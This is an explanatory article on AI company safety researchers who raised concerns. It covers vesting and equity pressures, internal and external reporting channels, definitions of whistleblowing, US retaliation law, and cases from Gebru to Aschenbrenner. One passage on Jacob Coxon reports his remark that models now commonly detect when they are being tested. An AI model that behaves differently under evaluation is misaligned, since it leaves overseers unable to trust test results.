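# AI researchers who raised safety concerns: whistleblowing, the barriers inside companies, and the case for leaving first

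## AI companies, their safety staff and the ways to raise a concern

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies employ safety researchers to find, measure or reduce the harm that AI systems cause. Some, especially those who study bias and discrimination, would call their field AI ethics, but their position inside a company is much the same, so the term "safety researchers" can include them.

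Since 2020 a number of safety researchers, along with a few engineers and executives, have warned that their employers were handling AI carelessly. Some spoke while still employed, and several of them lost their jobs. Others resigned first. Many of the warnings count as whistleblowing, in which a current or former member of an organisation discloses wrongdoing or danger there to someone who may be able to act on it. People disagree about whether it is better for a researcher to speak from inside or to leave first. The answer depends a good deal on facts about the job, such as what the staff can see, how the company pays them and whom they can tell.

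### What safety staff do and what they see

OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and it has long employed people to study how such a system could stay under human control. AGI safety research has also produced some of the best techniques for stopping today's language models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, as saying that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety and about 16 remained by that August. OpenAI set up a seven-person "mission alignment" team in 2024 and had dissolved it by February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

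Other staff test models before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the procedure. Staff first work out how a model might contribute to severe harm, which includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They then define tiers of risk. For example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biology and chemistry if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Staff then run tests that approximate these dangers. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so OpenAI also looks at other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave. Finally, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and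 records its reasons.

Much of this is judgement, as OpenAI acknowledges. Two competent people can look at the same results and disagree about a launch. The one who loses the argument then knows about a disagreement that hardly anyone outside the company has heard of.

Test results often concern models that nobody outside the company can use. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Outsiders learned this because OpenAI chose to publish it. The next month OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A company has much more reason to announce that it held back a model than to announce that it launched one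 over the objections of its own staff.

Security is even harder to judge from outside. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, has the model. Yet *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found it unclear whether leading developers used several recommended protections, including access controls and the detection of insider threats. The report also cites an index that scored 14 major developers on public transparency in 2024. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures against them. Those scores are old for this industry, and OpenAI has since published its framework to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, so outsiders now know more about the procedure. But an employee is far better placed to know whether the staff followed it for a particular launch.

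Even outsiders whom a company invites in cannot pass on everything they see. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to extensive internal data when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which could redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers to move faster. This may well be true, but the public gets the conclusions without most of the evidence for them. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers a report that has a private and a public version. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in question was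 low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A safety researcher might notice this sort of disagreement months before anyone else.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a public appeal, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments and none to share it with civil society, so current and former staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

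Staff do not see everything either. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and the company soon rehired him. Kokotajlo worked there at the time but said he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes. A safety researcher may know one model's test results in detail but have little idea why the leadership decided to release it.

### Salary, equity and vesting

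Staff at these companies usually earn a salary plus equity, meaning shares or similar rights. The equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, describes the usual start-up arrangement, in which a grant vests over four years. Nothing vests during the first year, known as the "cliff", and then a quarter of the grant vests at once. Anyone who leaves keeps the vested part and normally loses the rest.

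A hypothetical researcher has a grant of shares worth $2 million, which vests over four years, monthly after a one-year cliff. If she resigns after eleven months, she leaves with no shares. After twelve months she has $500,000 in shares, and she gains about $42,000 more each month. If she resigns after eighteen months, she keeps $750,000 and gives up $1.25 million. If the share price has tripled by then, she keeps $2.25 million and gives up $3.75 million. The better the company does, the more she gives up by resigning, and she would lose the same amount if she were dismissed.

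OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). Elon Musk's xAI reportedly made a similar change. OpenAI's stated aim was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before their first equity arrived. The motive was competition for talent, and the risks were presumably technical, but the change also helps a newcomer who objects to something early. Without the cliff, the invented researcher who leaves after eleven months keeps about $458,000, but still loses the larger sum that has yet to vest. OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, so equity is a large part of what many of its staff earn.

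Employees cannot always sell their vested shares when they want to. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded, so their employees can sell vested shares fairly freely. Holders of a private company's shares generally need a willing buyer and the company's consent, or have to wait until the company organises a sale. Walker notes that OpenAI's equity is much easier to sell than that of a typical start-up. Still, former employees who hold private shares may depend on the company for the chance to sell them for years after they leave. Vested equity can also be at risk of loss. Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million of it when he declined to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

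Equity also affects relations between colleagues. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists shared rewards among the reasons employees may censor themselves. If a launch would raise the value of everyone's shares, a researcher who wants to delay it is asking colleagues to wait for that gain.

### Whom an employee can tell

An employee can raise a concern with a manager, an internal hotline, the board, a regulator or legislator, outside researchers, or the press and the public, listed here from closest to most distant. Employees don't have to follow this order, though the closer recipients are usually quicker to reach and better able to understand the technical details.

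A manager can change a test plan or postpone a launch within days. OpenAI lists escalation by employees among the ways it detects possible safety incidents, which its staff then investigate and, where the law requires it, report to the authorities. But the manager may have made the decision that worries the employee. A hotline lets the employee bypass that manager. Microsoft tells its staff that they can report concerns about its safety framework through existing channels, anonymously if they wish, and promises protection from retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other harm in response to a concern). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes that promise and gives Microsoft 75% for its speak-up culture in 2025. A written promise doesn't show whether employees trust the channel, and the report stays inside the company.

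The board of directors is the last place to take a concern inside a company, and in principle the most powerful, because it can dismiss the chief executive. That power may mean little in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned, and three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

Outside the company, a regulator may be able to investigate and a legislator can try to change the law. Bommasani and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority about breaches. In August 2024, Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders wrote to Scott Wiener, a California state senator, that OpenAI's objections to his AI safety bill did not seem to be in good faith. The governor vetoed the bill the next month. Fortune reported that former OpenAI employees also joined an open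 letter that called on regulators to intervene in the company's restructuring and warned that the plan would strip the attorneys general of California and Delaware of their oversight powers.

Outside researchers have no such powers, but they can often judge technical evidence that a public official would not understand. An employee who talks to them may worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, a contract that forbids disclosing the company's non-public information. *Third-party compliance reviews* suggests remedies for formal reviews, including private interviews and a clear explanation from management of what the agreement covers, but an employee who approaches an academic on their own initiative has neither of these.

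The press and the public have no authority over a company, but they can put pressure on people who do. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race to build superhuman AI, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days. The heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown in the same week, so it is hard to say how much of the surge Coxon caused.

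The signers of the 2024 letter accepted that staff should first raise a concern through an anonymous process to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise. Until a company offered such a process, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements at the time prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies.

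### Exit and voice

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two basic responses to a failing organisation, leaving ("exit") and speaking up to remedy the fault ("voice"), and most later writers use these terms. Loyalty can make a person more likely to stay and speak up. Hirschman, an economist, worried that exit can undermine voice, because the people who leave first are often the most valuable members or the ones who care most about quality, and their complaints would have carried the most weight. He saw this in Nigeria's railways and in public schools, where departures took away the best critics without forcing an improvement. Kokotajlo's description of OpenAI in 2024 sounds similar, with safety staff "individually giving up" and those who cared about AGI safety increasingly on the margins, although this is one former employee's account and the company defended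 its safety record. A person can also leave and speak up at once. Hirschman remarked that people who make a spectacular exit come closer to voice than those who leave quietly, and a researcher who resigns with a public letter is doing something of this kind.

### Main cases, 2020 to 2026

| Date | Name | Company | Position when speaking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020 | Timnit Gebru | Google | Employed | Lost her job; she says Google fired her, Google says she resigned |
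| Feb 2021 | Margaret Mitchell | Google | Employed | Google fired her, citing breaches of its code of conduct |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Google | Departed | Became a prominent public voice on AI risk |
| Mar 2024 | Shane Jones | Microsoft | Employed | Microsoft blocked some of the image prompts he had flagged |
| Apr 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | Employed | OpenAI fired him, alleging a leak |
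| Apr 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Departed | Put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Departed | OpenAI dissolved the safety team he had co-led |
| June 2024 | Thirteen signers of *A Right to Warn* | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Five employed, eight departed | California's expert report on AI policy took up the letter in 2025 |
| Oct 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Departed | OpenAI disbanded his team |
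| Jan 2026 | Ryan Beiermeister | OpenAI | Employed | OpenAI fired her, alleging sexual discrimination, which she denies ; reported by Tech Brew |
| Feb 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Departing | Resigned with a public letter |
| Feb 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Departing | Resigned in a newspaper article against advertising in ChatGPT |
| Sept 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Departing | Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, according to Huamani |

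## What separates whistleblowing from leaking, dissent and resigning in protest

Journalists often call an AI researcher who criticises a former employer a whistleblower, whatever the researcher disclosed. Scholars define the word more narrowly, but they have disagreed for decades about what it should cover.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

Much of the research on the subject starts from Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational Dissidence*. These two management scholars include former members of an organisation as well as current ones, and they describe what whistleblowers disclose as "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control. A disclosure normally tells people something new, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* lists non-public information among the usual elements. If danger counts alongside wrongdoing, as it does in several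 later definitions, there are four conditions:

- the person is or was an insider
- the information is not public
- it concerns wrongdoing or danger within the organisation's control
- the recipient may be able to do something about it

The encyclopedia's example, Tyler Shultz, meets all four conditions. He was an employee of the blood-testing company Theranos who told a state regulator that the firm was deceiving people about how well its products worked.

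Near and Miceli say that internal auditors can be whistleblowers even though reporting problems is their job. They mention one at the US Defense Department who said he was moved against his will after he reported overcharging for aircraft parts. A safety researcher is in much the same position. Reporting a bad test result to her manager is ordinary work, but if the manager suppresses it and she goes to the board, she is blowing the whistle. Near and Miceli exclude anyone with the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who cancels an unsafe launch is not a whistleblower.

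The condition about wrongdoing is the hardest to apply to AI. Near and Miceli take their concept of legitimacy from the sociologist Max Weber. A practice is legitimate if the organisation's members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to do it. For example, some firms once made employees buy the firm's products, and lost the authority to do so when employees refused to accept the rule. The whistleblower judges whether a practice is wrong, but someone who merely suggests improvements to things they dislike may be engaged in some other form of dissent. A researcher might think her company is training more capable models faster than anyone can learn to control them, even though no law forbids this and most of her colleagues accept it. She may sincerely think it immoral, which would be enough for Near and Miceli, but her managers will say that she just dislikes the strategy.

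A definition of whistleblowing is more useful here if it covers danger as well as wrongdoing. Transparency International's definition, cited in *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, includes "hazardous activities". A European definition in *The role of whistleblowers in protecting the safety and integrity of the food supply* covers any "threat or harm to the public interest". Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, include misconduct that is only potentially dangerous to the public. If danger counts, a researcher who worries that her company is moving too fast still has to show that there is a danger, which is difficult, but she doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule.

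*Whistleblowing: A Restrictive Definition and Interpretation* (Jubb, 1999) defines the term much more narrowly, as a "dissenting act of public accusation". The person must make the accusation freely and to an external party, and has to be disloyal to the organisation to do so, because the organisation has rights over the information. On this account, an employee with evidence of skipped safety tests blows the whistle if she takes it to a newspaper, but not if she takes it to the board.

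Dawson (2000), in *Whistleblowing: A Broad Definition and Some Issues for Australia*, objected that whistleblowing is meant to put a wrong right, and if people inside the organisation can do that, nobody may need to go public. In the Australian and American studies Dawson reviewed, the great majority of whistleblowers reported internally first and expected their organisation to support them. Jubb's definition would cover only what they did after that had failed. Dawson's argument seems stronger, at least for AI companies, where a manager can postpone a launch faster than any regulator can. Dawson's own definition, which borrows heavily from Jubb's, also covers wrongdoing that the person suspects or anticipates. This matters in AI, where most of the harm people fear hasn't happened yet.

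Writers also disagree about motive. The encyclopedia lists an intention to solve the problem among the usual elements of whistleblowing, and Kumar and Santoro think that whistleblowing needs a proper intent to be justified. Jubb's definition leaves motive out. Dawson points out that much social security fraud comes to light only because ex-partners report it, presumably not always for the public good. Evidence that a safety test was falsified would be just as worth checking if it came from a resentful researcher as from a selfless one, so the definition should probably leave out motive.

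Whether a researcher still has a reason to blow the whistle after quitting depends on what whistleblowing is for. The philosopher Michael Davis, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks the point is to avoid complicity, so an employee must speak if her work will otherwise contribute to a serious wrong. His theory covers only current insiders, so it excludes Edward Snowden and the tobacco industry's Jeffrey Wigand, which many people find hard to accept. The theory is right that a researcher who quits stops contributing, but the danger may continue, and she still knows about it. Richard De George bases the case for whistleblowing on preventing harm to society, a reason that still applies after she leaves.

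### Dissent, leaks, resignations and general warnings

An employee who argues in a meeting that a model needs two more weeks of testing is dissenting. She alleges no wrongdoing and is talking to the people who would normally decide. Scholars disagree about where internal whistleblowing begins, but Near and Miceli report one view that the complaint must go to someone besides the immediate supervisor. Jubb held that a concern becomes dissent if the person keeps expressing it. Dawson found this disturbing because the person may be defending the organisation's stated values while everyone else ignores them, as a researcher might be if she keeps quoting her company's published safety policy at meetings.

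Leaking means disclosing confidential information without permission. Someone who leaks a new model's launch date to a reporter has revealed neither wrongdoing nor danger. But a leak can also be whistleblowing, depending on what the person disclosed and to whom. In those cases, the employer and the employee tend to describe the act differently. OpenAI, for instance, alleged a leak when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024.

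Someone who resigns in protest publicly gives an objection to the employer's conduct as their reason for leaving, but doesn't have to reveal anything secret. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, which was already public. Her objection drew on her experience of the company, but readers could judge most of it without inside information. Someone who reveals hidden wrongdoing or danger in a resignation letter is also a whistleblower.

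A general public warning differs from whistleblowing because it doesn't accuse a particular employer. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he warned about AI as a whole and said that Google had acted responsibly. His warning carried weight because of his expertise, and an equally eminent professor who had never worked at a company could have given much the same warning.

De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, also distinguishes whistleblowing, which a person does alone, from protest, which a group does. By that standard, the thirteen signers of *A Right to Warn* were protesters. De Maria also thinks that people move back and forth between the two. For example, Paul van Buitenen, an auditor at the European Commission, found fraud there in 1998, lost faith in the official channels and sent a 34-page letter with 600 pages of documents to the president of the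 Green group in the European Parliament. Politicians then campaigned using his evidence. De Maria's requirement that a whistleblower suffer for the disclosure is less persuasive, because it would exclude an employee whose company thanked them for reporting a danger and then fixed it.

### Haugen, Lemoine, Balaji and Coxon

Frances Haugen is the clear case. She was a product manager at Facebook who worked on misinformation, and she took thousands of internal documents when she left in May 2021, according to Gizmodo. She became the source for a Wall Street Journal series, which reported, among other things, that Facebook had played down its own research on the harm Instagram did to some young users. She also went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021) reported that Whistleblower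 Aid, a nonprofit that represented her, filed her disclosures. Just Security counted eight complaints, all accusing Facebook of misleading statements or omissions that could matter to investors.

Haugen's written statement to the Senate, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), argued that Facebook's products "harm children, stoke division, weaken our democracy". Much of that may be legal, but misleading investors is not, so her complaints compared Facebook's public statements with its internal documents. For example, she alleged that Facebook reported removing over 90% of hate speech while internal records put the figure at 3–5%, according to Syracuse Law Review's *Like. Share. Repost. Harm?* In her Senate testimony, she accused the company of misleading the public about children's safety and about how well its AI systems worked, according to EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook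 Whistleblower* (2021). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, replied that the testimony gave a "false picture of the company", according to KION's *Facebook whistleblower testifies company ‘is operating in the shadows’*. Haugen is a whistleblower whether or not Zuckerberg was right, because she gave regulators and legislators hidden evidence that they could check.

Blake Lemoine is a harder case. In 2021, as an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, he began testing LaMDA, a chatbot not yet open to the public, for discriminatory and hateful speech. His conversations with it persuaded him that it was sentient, or able to feel. He took this claim to executives, who investigated and rejected it. In June 2022 he went to the Washington Post and published a transcript. He described this as "sharing a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers". Google had already put him on leave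 for breaching confidentiality, and it dismissed him in July.

Lemoine was an insider, the conversations were not public, and he thought Google was mistreating a person. Most experts thought he was wrong. A model trained on human writing will produce fluent talk about feelings whether or not it has any, so the transcript was weak evidence. Lemoine had also put it together from several sessions, and he said he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist.

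Someone who reports a concern in good faith but turns out to be mistaken generally still counts as a whistleblower. If the allegation had to be true, nobody could know whether they were blowing the whistle until an investigation had finished, and the people who most need protection are those who report before then. Near and Miceli leave the judgement of wrongness to the whistleblower, and Dawson accepts that an allegation may turn out to be incorrect. But sincerity alone seems too little to justify a disclosure. Kumar and Santoro ask whether a justified disclosure is informative, truthful and supported by evidence. Lemoine told the public something about an unreleased system and evidently believed what he said, but his evidence was poor. He fits Near and Miceli's definition, though his grounds were probably too weak to justify the breach. An engineer who misread an ambiguous test for bioweapons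 knowledge and reported it in good faith would have a much stronger claim.

Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI for nearly four years, helped collect data for training its models, and left in August 2024. That October he told the New York Times that the company had broken copyright law by training on other people's work without permission. OpenAI replied that its use of publicly available data was lawful. Balaji also published an essay that went through the legal test for "fair use", the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. He died in November 2024, and the San Francisco medical examiner ruled the death a suicide.

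Balaji counts as a whistleblower about alleged illegality, though he wasn't reporting that a model was unsafe. His case is weaker on the information he disclosed, because people already knew that OpenAI trained its models on text from the internet, and anyone could have written much of the essay. As an insider, he added first-hand knowledge of how the company had gathered the data. The Times, which was suing OpenAI, named him in a court filing that November as someone likely to have relevant documents. The courts had not settled the legal question when he spoke, so his legal argument could have failed even if all his facts were correct.

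Of these cases, the whistleblower label fits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic least well. The headline of Axios' *Scoop* called him a whistleblower, while the headline on Huamani's Associated Press story called him a researcher. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and said it was now commonplace for models to detect when people are testing them.

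Some of this is inside information, and outsiders would like to know how staff at a leading company think. Axios's headline is also defensible if anticipated wrongdoing counts. But Coxon pointed to no decision, document or broken commitment that a regulator could investigate, and he noted that serious leaders in the industry had spoken publicly about possible human extinction. He is better described as someone who resigned in protest and gave a general warning. Even so, his warning may well be more important than most whistleblowers' disclosures.

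### Why the label matters

Legal protection depends on what a person disclosed and to whom, so a researcher whom newspapers call a whistleblower may be less safe than she thinks. The SEC's rules barred Facebook from retaliating against Haugen for what she told the regulator and Congress, but they didn't cover what she gave the Wall Street Journal, so Facebook could possibly sue her over that, according to Syracuse Law Review. British law protects a worker who discloses information that he or she reasonably believes tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing, but not one who makes a "mere allegation", as Kingsley Napley's *No protection for “whistleblowers” who fail to disclose factual information* (2018) explains.

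The word "whistleblower" also affects whether people believe her. *Those who listen* describes how a researcher heard three people's accounts of fraud in financial services, treated two as legitimate whistleblowing and dismissed the third. Journalists make similar choices, often in a hurry. The word leads readers to expect evidence of misconduct, and when there is none, the company can easily rebut an accusation the person never made. But a company can also use the lack of documents to dismiss a serious warning as resentment.

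AI companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential, including details of their security and dangerous abilities their models have shown. Disclosing these carelessly could cause the harm a safety researcher wants to prevent. Calling a disclosure whistleblowing suggests that the public's interest in it may outweigh the reasons for secrecy. Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that companies' secrecy about their algorithms can hide discrimination, and that protecting whistleblowers is one way to correct this. One of Katyal's examples is Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements when he revealed how Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed. A researcher who resigns and relies only on public facts doesn't have to justify disclosing secrets, though she may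 still have signed a promise not to criticise the company.

From here on, "whistleblowing" has the broad sense. It includes reports to a board or hotline, disclosures by former staff, warnings of danger where nobody has broken a law, and reports that had good grounds but turn out to be wrong. "Protest resignation" means leaving and publicly objecting to the employer's conduct, and some people who do this are also whistleblowers. If someone has revealed nothing specific about the employer, "warning" is the more accurate word, even if newspapers used another.

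## Retaliation and the difficulty of proving it

An employee who accuses her company of retaliation claims that she raised a concern, that she then suffered some harm at work, and that the concern was the reason for it. Her emails will usually prove that she raised the concern, and a dismissal letter proves the harm, so the dispute is nearly always about whether one caused the other.

Retaliation can take forms other than dismissal. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the US Supreme Court ruled that it includes anything serious enough to deter a reasonable worker from complaining. The railway had moved a forklift operator to harder and dirtier work on the tracks after she complained of sexual harassment. A safety researcher might lose the computing power she needs for her experiments, or her place in the meetings where the company decides on launches. Retaliation of this kind is easy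 to carry out and hard to document, and the best-known disputes at AI companies are about dismissals.

### How courts look for the cause

American courts often assess retaliation claims in three steps, which the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a case about discrimination in hiring. First, the employee offers evidence that makes a link between the concern and the harm plausible. The employer then states a legitimate reason for what it did. Finally, the employee tries to show that this reason is a pretext, a cover for the real one. Jurors who disbelieve the employer's reason may infer that the real reason was unlawful, but they don't have to.

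Timing is often the first evidence of retaliation, because a dismissal two days after a complaint looks more suspicious than one two years later. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court said that a gap of twenty months suggested no causal link at all, and it cited lower courts that had found even three or four months too long when the employee had no other evidence.

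The timing of a dismissal is weak evidence of retaliation against a safety researcher. A payroll clerk who reports a fraud probably does so once in a career, but a safety researcher may raise concerns every week as part of the job. Almost any dismissal will therefore come soon after a concern, and the company can point out that it kept her on after all the earlier ones.

Courts also examine the employer's stated reason. They consider whether the employer recorded it at the time, gave the same reason throughout, and followed its own disciplinary procedure. An employer who first blames budget cuts and later blames poor performance is less credible. Safety researchers handle confidential material every day and often talk to outside experts, so many of them have probably broken some rule about information at some point. A company that wants a reason to dismiss one may find it easily. But some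 researchers do mishandle secrets, and raising a concern can't give them immunity.

The most useful evidence is often how the company treated comparable staff. If five people sent the same kind of document to outsiders and the company fired only the one who had complained to the board, the rule about documents probably doesn't explain the firing. But a safety team may have only a few members, with no two in the same position. The company also holds the disciplinary records, and an employee normally sees them only by suing. Most of the disputes described below never led to a lawsuit.

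#### But-for causes and contributing factors

Laws differ in how strong the causal link must be between an employee's concern and the employer's decision to act against them. A "but-for" standard is met only if the employer would have decided differently had the employee not raised the concern. Under the weaker "contributing factor" standard, the concern need only have played some part in the decision.

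Suppose a researcher complains to the board about skipped safety tests. Two months later she emails a test plan to an academic without permission. The company normally gives a written warning for this, but her manager, still angry about the complaint, fires her. She would have kept her job if she hadn't sent the email, and would have received only a warning if she hadn't complained, so both are but-for causes and she should win under either standard.

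Now suppose that the company fires everyone who sends out a test plan. The manager is still angry and perhaps glad of the excuse, but the employee would have lost her job anyway, so her complaint is not a but-for cause. It may still have been a contributing factor. Under laws that use the contributing-factor standard, the company can escape liability if it proves by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired her regardless, which requires much stronger proof than showing that this was more likely than not.

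Both standards depend on what the company would have done if the employee had never complained. Under a but-for standard, the employee has to prove this, usually without the company's records, while the contributing-factor standard moves the burden to the company, which has the records.

In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Supreme Court required but-for causation for retaliation claims under the main federal law against employment discrimination. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies, uses the contributing-factor standard. California's general whistleblower law uses the same standard, as the state's highest court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Several of the leading AI companies are based in California. Neither standard helps a researcher if the law doesn't protect the concern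 they raised.

Even under the easier standard, a case can take more than a decade. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew his reports. UBS fired him in 2012 and blamed cost-cutting. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he hadn't proved that UBS meant to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he didn't have to prove this. The following year the appeals court threw out the verdict again, this time because of how the trial judge had explained "contributing factor" to the jury. Thirteen years had passed since the firing, and an AI researcher's warning would be useless long before then.

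### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, submitted a paper to an academic conference about the dangers of large language models. It covered the energy needed to train them, the racist and sexist language in text scraped from the internet, and the risk that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. Google already used such models in its search engine.

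That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising the company's diversity efforts and describing what had happened to the paper. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation and was making it effective immediately because parts of the group email were not what it expected from a manager.

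Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had sent the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, although Google asked for two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues answered with what a court would call comparator evidence. They said reviewers often got a day's notice or less, and Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the reviewers of his own papers had looked for sensitive material and had never judged how well he covered earlier research.

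It is easier to judge whether she resigned or Google fired her. She had offered to leave at a later date, under certain conditions, but Google ended her job that day. "Fired" describes this better than "resigned", though Google maintains that she resigned.

Google wrote that it was ending her job immediately because of an email in which she had complained about the company, so her speaking up was at least part of the reason for the timing. Google would say that it objected to how she complained, especially as a manager, and employers do have some freedom to punish that. It is unclear whether managers rejected the paper for the reasons Dean gave or because it criticised a technology Google was selling. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how the episode had affected staff and ordered a review. Google changed some procedures in February 2021 but did not publish the review's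 findings.

Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021 Google locked her out of her account. Axios reported that she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google said she had moved thousands of files to outside accounts. It fired her on 19 February, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and that the files included confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

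Google's case is stronger here than in Gebru's. Large companies treat bulk copying of files as a security warning no matter who does it, and Google would quite plausibly have fired someone with no grievance for the same thing. But this is a guess, because nobody outside the company has seen how it treated other employees who moved files. The alleged misconduct clearly grew out of her concern, though, since she was searching for evidence to support it.

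Many employees are tempted to do the same, and when the employer finds out can matter a great deal in court. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper dismissed a secretary who had copied confidential documents as protection in case she lost her job, but it learned of the copying only after she sued for age discrimination. The Supreme Court held that an employer can't excuse a firing with misconduct it discovered later, although the discovery can reduce what the employee recovers. Google knew about the files before it dismissed Mitchell, so it could cite them as its reason.

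No court has ruled on either dismissal.

### Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He gave his version two months later on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The newsletter writer thezvi rightly introduced it in *OpenAI #8* as what happened "at least according to Leopold".

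By this account, Aschenbrenner wrote in a 2023 memo that OpenAI's security was badly inadequate to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights or key algorithms. He showed the memo to colleagues and some of the leadership. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. The leak concerned a separate document, which he described as harmless brainstorming and had shared with three outside researchers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) repeats this claim. He said that he had removed anything sensitive first and that colleagues often asked outsiders for feedback. When he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which he thought was public knowledge.

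He also said that when the company dismissed him, it told him the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. If so, this is about as direct as evidence of a but-for cause gets. It would mean that without the memo, the document would have earned him only a warning, as in the hypothetical case of the emailed test plan.

OpenAI said that the security concerns he raised, including to its board, did not lead to his departure. The two sides agree that he wrote the memo, that he shared a document outside the company and that OpenAI fired him. They disagree about the conversation that would show why he was fired, and neither has published a recording or written record of it. The timing also gives his account little support, because months passed between the memo and the firing. His account is specific enough to take seriously, but it is one person's recollection of a meeting in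 which he lost his job.

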